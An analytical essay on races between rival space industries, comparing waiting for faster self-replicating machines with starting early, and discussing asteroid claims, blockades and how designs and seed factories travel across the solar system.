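Kennedy (2013) points out in *The Wait Calculation* that a crew that leaves at the best moment arrives before anyone who leaves earlier or later. But the best departure date depends heavily on how fast people expect technology to improve. Kennedy assumed that top speeds would grow by 1.4 per cent a year, and found that nobody could reach Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, in less than 712 years from 2006. Heller calculated that top speeds grew by 4.7 per cent a year from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, but did not claim that the trend will continue.

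Kennedy also thought it irrational to put off a voyage in the hope of a breakthrough. He reasons, in a passage quoted on the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams, that overall growth is the sum of progress in many fields, so a single discovery is unlikely to lift it far above the trend. A follower that hopes to leapfrog is counting on such a discovery, since going from machines that double every year to ones that double every four days would be a roughly ninetyfold jump in the doubling rate. Smaller jumps do happen, and Heller notes that the speed record has leapt whenever a new technology arrived.

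Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two ships. The first covers a distance $L$ at speed $v_1$, and the second leaves after a delay $d$ at a higher speed $v_2$. The second ship arrives first if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d.$$

In Heller's example, the faster ship saves 78 years of flight, which easily covers the 33-year delay.

Two rivals who both understand this might wait a long time, until the technology is mature. Sandberg argues that the richer side has no reason to launch early unless it expects further improvements in speed to be worth less than its advantage in resources. If both wait that long, the richer side wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places and give them more energy. The poorer side could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable destinations, but if the richer side found out, it could do the same. The poorer side therefore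 has a reason to launch early and in secret.

The poorer side also has a chance if dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both sides can reach that limit, extra energy can't safely make a probe faster, and each additional probe improves a side's odds of arriving first without guaranteeing it.

### Growing while waiting

An industry can switch to better machines while it grows, whereas a ship already in flight can't use a better engine designed after it left. Suppose a state wants to grow its industry a million-fold, which takes 20 doublings. Suppose also that today's best machines double in number every year, and that engineers halve this doubling time every four years, the slower end of Forethought's range for robots.

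| Plan | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|
| Start now and never upgrade | 20 years |
| Wait 7 years, then start and never upgrade | 13 years |
| Start now and keep upgrading | Under 9 years |

Starting now and upgrading the machines beats waiting for better ones, assuming each improvement reaches the whole industry at once. That is a fair approximation when most of the equipment is new. Waiting does beat starting with machines that never improve, just as it does for starships.

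Upgrading is harder when the new machines belong to a different generation. As with a leader that switches late, diverting all the old factories' output to building new machines gives no more growth than landing a seed of new machines $T_2/T_1$ times the old factories' size, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the old and new doubling times. Suppose a follower lands ordinary factories that double every year, and the new machines arrive ten years later, when its industry has grown 1,024-fold. The table compares this follower with one that waited for the new machines and then landed a seed the same size as the first follower's.

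| Doubling time of the new machines | Equivalent seed, compared with the one the waiting follower lands | Time gained by not waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 512 times as large | 4.5 years |
| 1 month | 85 times as large | About 6 months |
| 4 days | 11 times as large | 2 weeks |

If the next generation of machines is only twice as fast, a follower should start with the old ones. But if the new machines can double their number every four days, spending ten years building old factories saves only two weeks, even if those factories can build the new machines as easily as they copy themselves. The follower would do better to spend the money on research if doing so made the new machines available more than two weeks sooner.

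The old factories might still be worth having because they occupy sites and can earn revenue sooner. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) discusses the idea that a later probe will always overtake an earlier one, and notes that this matters less when the sender cares about something other than arriving first. Similarly, a company that can sell lunar oxygen this decade has no reason to wait for a nanofactory.

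This makes it unlikely that rival space industries would all wait for mature technology, as Sandberg's starship builders might. Sandberg also shows how a group with fewer resources can win a race between starships by growing first. One group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 83 per cent of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. The other group could manage only 55 per cent of the speed of light, so its probes would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and then uses their energy for the long trip, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to spend at least seven years gathering resources, but no more than 40.

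The richer group loses this race only because it makes the serious mistake of not claiming the nearby stars first, which Sandberg says it could have done. The other group's plan also fails if it takes too long to put new resources to use. An earlier estimate put this at 40 years, which would use up the whole margin.

### How many doublings are left

The time that a follower can afford to wait depends on how soon the leader runs out of room. Take a leader with a million tonnes of industry, or $10^9$ kilograms, and suppose that $10^{23}$ kilograms of material is available, a little under a third of the mass of Mercury. The leader can grow by a factor of $10^{14}$, which takes

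$$\log_2 10^{14} \approx 46.5 \text{ doublings}.$$

About 46 doublings take 46 years at one a year, nearly four years at one a month, and two and a half years at one every 20 days.

To end up with the larger share, a follower has to reach half of the total before the leader does. The leader gets there after 45.5 doublings. A follower with a 100-tonne seed is 10,000 times smaller at the start, so it needs 58.8. Its latest possible start, counted from the day when the leader has a million tonnes, is therefore

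$$45.5\,T_1 - 58.8\,T_2.$$

| Leader's doubling time | Time until the leader alone would use everything | Latest start with one-week machines | Latest start with four-day machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46 years | 44 years | 45 years |
| 1 month | 3.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 20 days | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

A follower has longer to develop something better if the leader's machines are slower. It could spend four decades on research and still win against a leader whose factories double every year. If the leader rebuilds its conventional factories to double every month, the follower has about three years. Using machines that double in four days instead of a week saves only a few months, so a follower that already has one-week machines should not wait long for four-day ones.

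The amount of material has only a small effect on how long a follower can wait. The main asteroid belt has a mass of about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ kilograms, a fortieth of the figure used above, so using it all takes only about five fewer doublings. Against a leader that doubles yearly, a follower whose machines double weekly would have to start within 39 years instead of 44.

A planet would also be much harder to use up than the asteroids. Lifting rock off Mercury takes up to nine megajoules per kilogram. If a tenth of that energy stayed on the planet as heat, and the surface radiated it away at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), removing $10^{23}$ kilograms would take about 600 years. Asteroids have weak gravity and far more surface for their mass, so an industry could take them apart faster. The shorter times in the table are therefore more believable for the asteroid belt than for Mercury.

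In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) imagine an industry that triples every year once it no longer needs supplies from Earth. Its energy use would pass that of the United States in about 11 years and reach a million times that level 12 years later. At that rate, the 40,000 tonnes in the larger version of their plan would grow to $10^{23}$ kilograms in about 32 years.

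The shortage would come with little warning. A leader that starts with a million tonnes and doubles yearly would leave at least 99.9 per cent of the material untouched for its first 36 years.

### Claiming resources without using them

The leader may be able to shut the follower out much earlier by claiming asteroids it can't yet use. The main belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across. Putting a one-tonne robot on each of a million of them would take a million tonnes of robots, as much as the mass of the leader's whole industry at the start of the table. The leader could therefore put a robot on nearly every large asteroid some 40 doublings before it needed the rock.

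In his essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that seizing space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. Suppose a technological lead gives one country 90 per cent of world output. If nobody claims space resources, the leader eventually runs out of technology to invent and stops growing, and the others catch up. But if it claims 90 per cent of the solar system before then, the others will have only a tenth of the resources even after copying all its technology. *how to make the future better* makes the same argument about a single company.

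Davidson leaves open whether claiming resources would turn a modest lead into a large one. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of space, especially if other countries realised that a larger share would put them at its mercy. It could get more if being first to an asteroid counted for more than being rich, or if it convinced others that it would respect their sovereignty on Earth.

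The argument can also favour the follower. A technological lead becomes permanent if its owner holds it while most resources are still free, and after a leapfrog the follower holds that lead. If the asteroids are still unclaimed, the follower could use its faster machines to take most of them. Metzger and colleagues predict a "perpetual lead" for the first nation to build a robotic space industry, but only over a nation that starts "the same capability second". Their study deliberately leaves out nanotechnology.

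If the leader has already claimed the asteroids, the outcome depends on whether the follower respects those claims. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating asteroids or planets, so the follower could reject the claims on legal grounds. Sandberg assumes that claims are inviolable because a civilisation that can turn matter directly into energy could destroy its resources as soon as an invader arrived. The invader would have used up resources in the attack and gained none, so attacking would be irrational unless it wanted something else.

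The threat to destroy resources before a follower can seize them is much weaker when the leader has ordinary factories. The leader could wreck its own mines and power stations, but a follower with better machines would have little use for them. Nuclear explosives might shatter a small asteroid, but the follower could still mine the fragments. A follower racing for supremacy might also attack even at a loss to itself, since it gains on the leader whenever the leader loses more.

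A follower with far greater productive power could quickly replace what it lost in such an attack. If taking a group of asteroids destroyed half its industry, machines that double in number every four days would replace the loss in four days. The follower could also concentrate its forces. A leader with a billion tonnes of equipment spread evenly over a million asteroids would have a thousand tonnes on each. An ordinary rocky asteroid a kilometre across weighs about 1.3 billion tonnes. If the follower turned a tenth of one such asteroid into machines, it would have 130,000 times as much equipment as the leader had at any one site.

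To get that far, the follower needs one asteroid where it can grow undisturbed. At four days per doubling, a 100-tonne seed would take less than three months to build that much equipment. The leader would have its best chance to enforce its claims before then. The threat of retaliation on Earth might also deter the follower, however many machines it had in space. A leader with a large nuclear arsenal could protect its asteroids by threatening the follower's cities, although the follower might doubt that the leader would start a nuclear war over an asteroid.

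The leader might find it easier to stop the follower from launching than to guard a million asteroids. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Davidson discussed whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, would put interceptors in orbit. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or striking American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut others out but refrain from using them.

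A blockade of this kind could stop a follower whatever machines it had, since a seed that never leaves Earth can't use an asteroid. But the follower could let fast machines multiply on its own territory, where nobody else has a claim, and then build far more rockets, decoys and lasers than the blockade was designed to handle, so the blockade would have to be ready before those machines were.

### Designs by radio, factories by rocket

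A radio signal takes 14 to 31 minutes to travel between Earth and the middle of the asteroid belt, and about four hours to reach Neptune. A seed factory takes about three days to reach the Moon, and would take roughly 15 months to reach the middle of the belt on the path that needs the least fuel. Efficient launches from Earth to Mars are possible only for a few weeks every 26 months, according to *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, an article from the investment firm a16z. A newcomer bound for the belt wouldn't have to wait so long, because some suitable asteroid is nearly always in a good position.

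The newcomer loses a little over one doubling during a 15-month trip if its machines double every year, and about 115 if they double every four days. In the four-day case, the trip is longer than the crossover, which by the formula takes about 40 days if the newcomer's seed starts at a thousandth of the leader's size.

Travel also limits how quickly the newcomer can spread. A 100-tonne seed of machines that double every four days would use up a kilometre-sized asteroid in about three months. To keep growing, the newcomer would have to send seeds to other asteroids, and those trips could take a year or more. Once machines double in days, ship speed and the number of places already occupied matter more than the doubling time.

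An established leader would be better off if it could get the new design. Suppose the newcomer lands on an empty asteroid and two months later sends out thousands of new seeds, which take a year to arrive. The leader has only a million tonnes of industry, so the newcomer overtakes it before the seeds leave. But if the leader gets the design within that year, it can send it to all its sites within an hour. The sites that can immediately build a working seed will start multiplying on hundreds of thousands of asteroids before the newcomer's ships reach them. The leader could trail in production for most of a year and still end up with most of the belt.

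This gives the leader much longer to respond than the 40 days it would have if both sides were growing in the same place. It also gives the newcomer a reason to attack the leader's sites while the newcomer is ahead, or to hide what it is doing until its seeds have arrived. The newcomer could disguise its first factory as an ordinary mine, but a factory that used up an asteroid in three months would give off so much heat that infrared telescopes might detect it.

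How much the leader can do by radio depends on what its sites can build. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to learn a skill once and pass it on electronically to all the others. A site might be able to build a faster conventional factory from instructions alone, but a molecular factory would still need its first assemblers.

Specialisation would cause another delay. In the same plan, a single laboratory on the Moon might make computer chips for many sites, and different zones of the solar system would supply metals and ices. A site in the asteroid belt could receive the design for a new machine in half an hour, then wait a year for the chip it needed from the Moon. The more the leader had specialised to make its old industry efficient, the less it would gain from having sites everywhere.

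The leader could get around this by sending the first assemblers as freight. They might weigh only grams, and light cargo is easier to accelerate. Heller describes proposals to use lasers to push gram-sized sails to a fifth of the speed of light. A sail at that speed could reach the belt from Earth in a little over an hour, but it would have no way to stop. Even at 50 kilometres a second, a capsule could arrive in about two months when the asteroid was closest to Earth. A leader with lasers at its destination might be able to slow the capsule down, while a newcomer heading for an empty asteroid would have to include a braking system in the capsule.

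A young space industry might not have sites in the asteroid belt. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) predicts that most space industry will move there only when remote control from Earth becomes less important. Until then, a leader would probably stay near the Moon, where signals from Earth arrive in just over a second. A newcomer that left for the belt during that time would have as far to go as the leader and could claim the asteroids first.

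A follower might also do better to head towards the Sun, to Mercury. Sunlight there is on average nearly seven times as strong as at Earth and about 50 times as strong as in the middle of the belt, so a solar-powered industry could collect the energy for its next doubling much sooner. The trip is difficult because a spacecraft falling towards the Sun gains speed that it must shed before landing. One solar-sail design would have taken about three and a half years to get there. A leader with sites only in the belt could transmit a new design to Mercury within an hour, but it would have no factory there to receive it.
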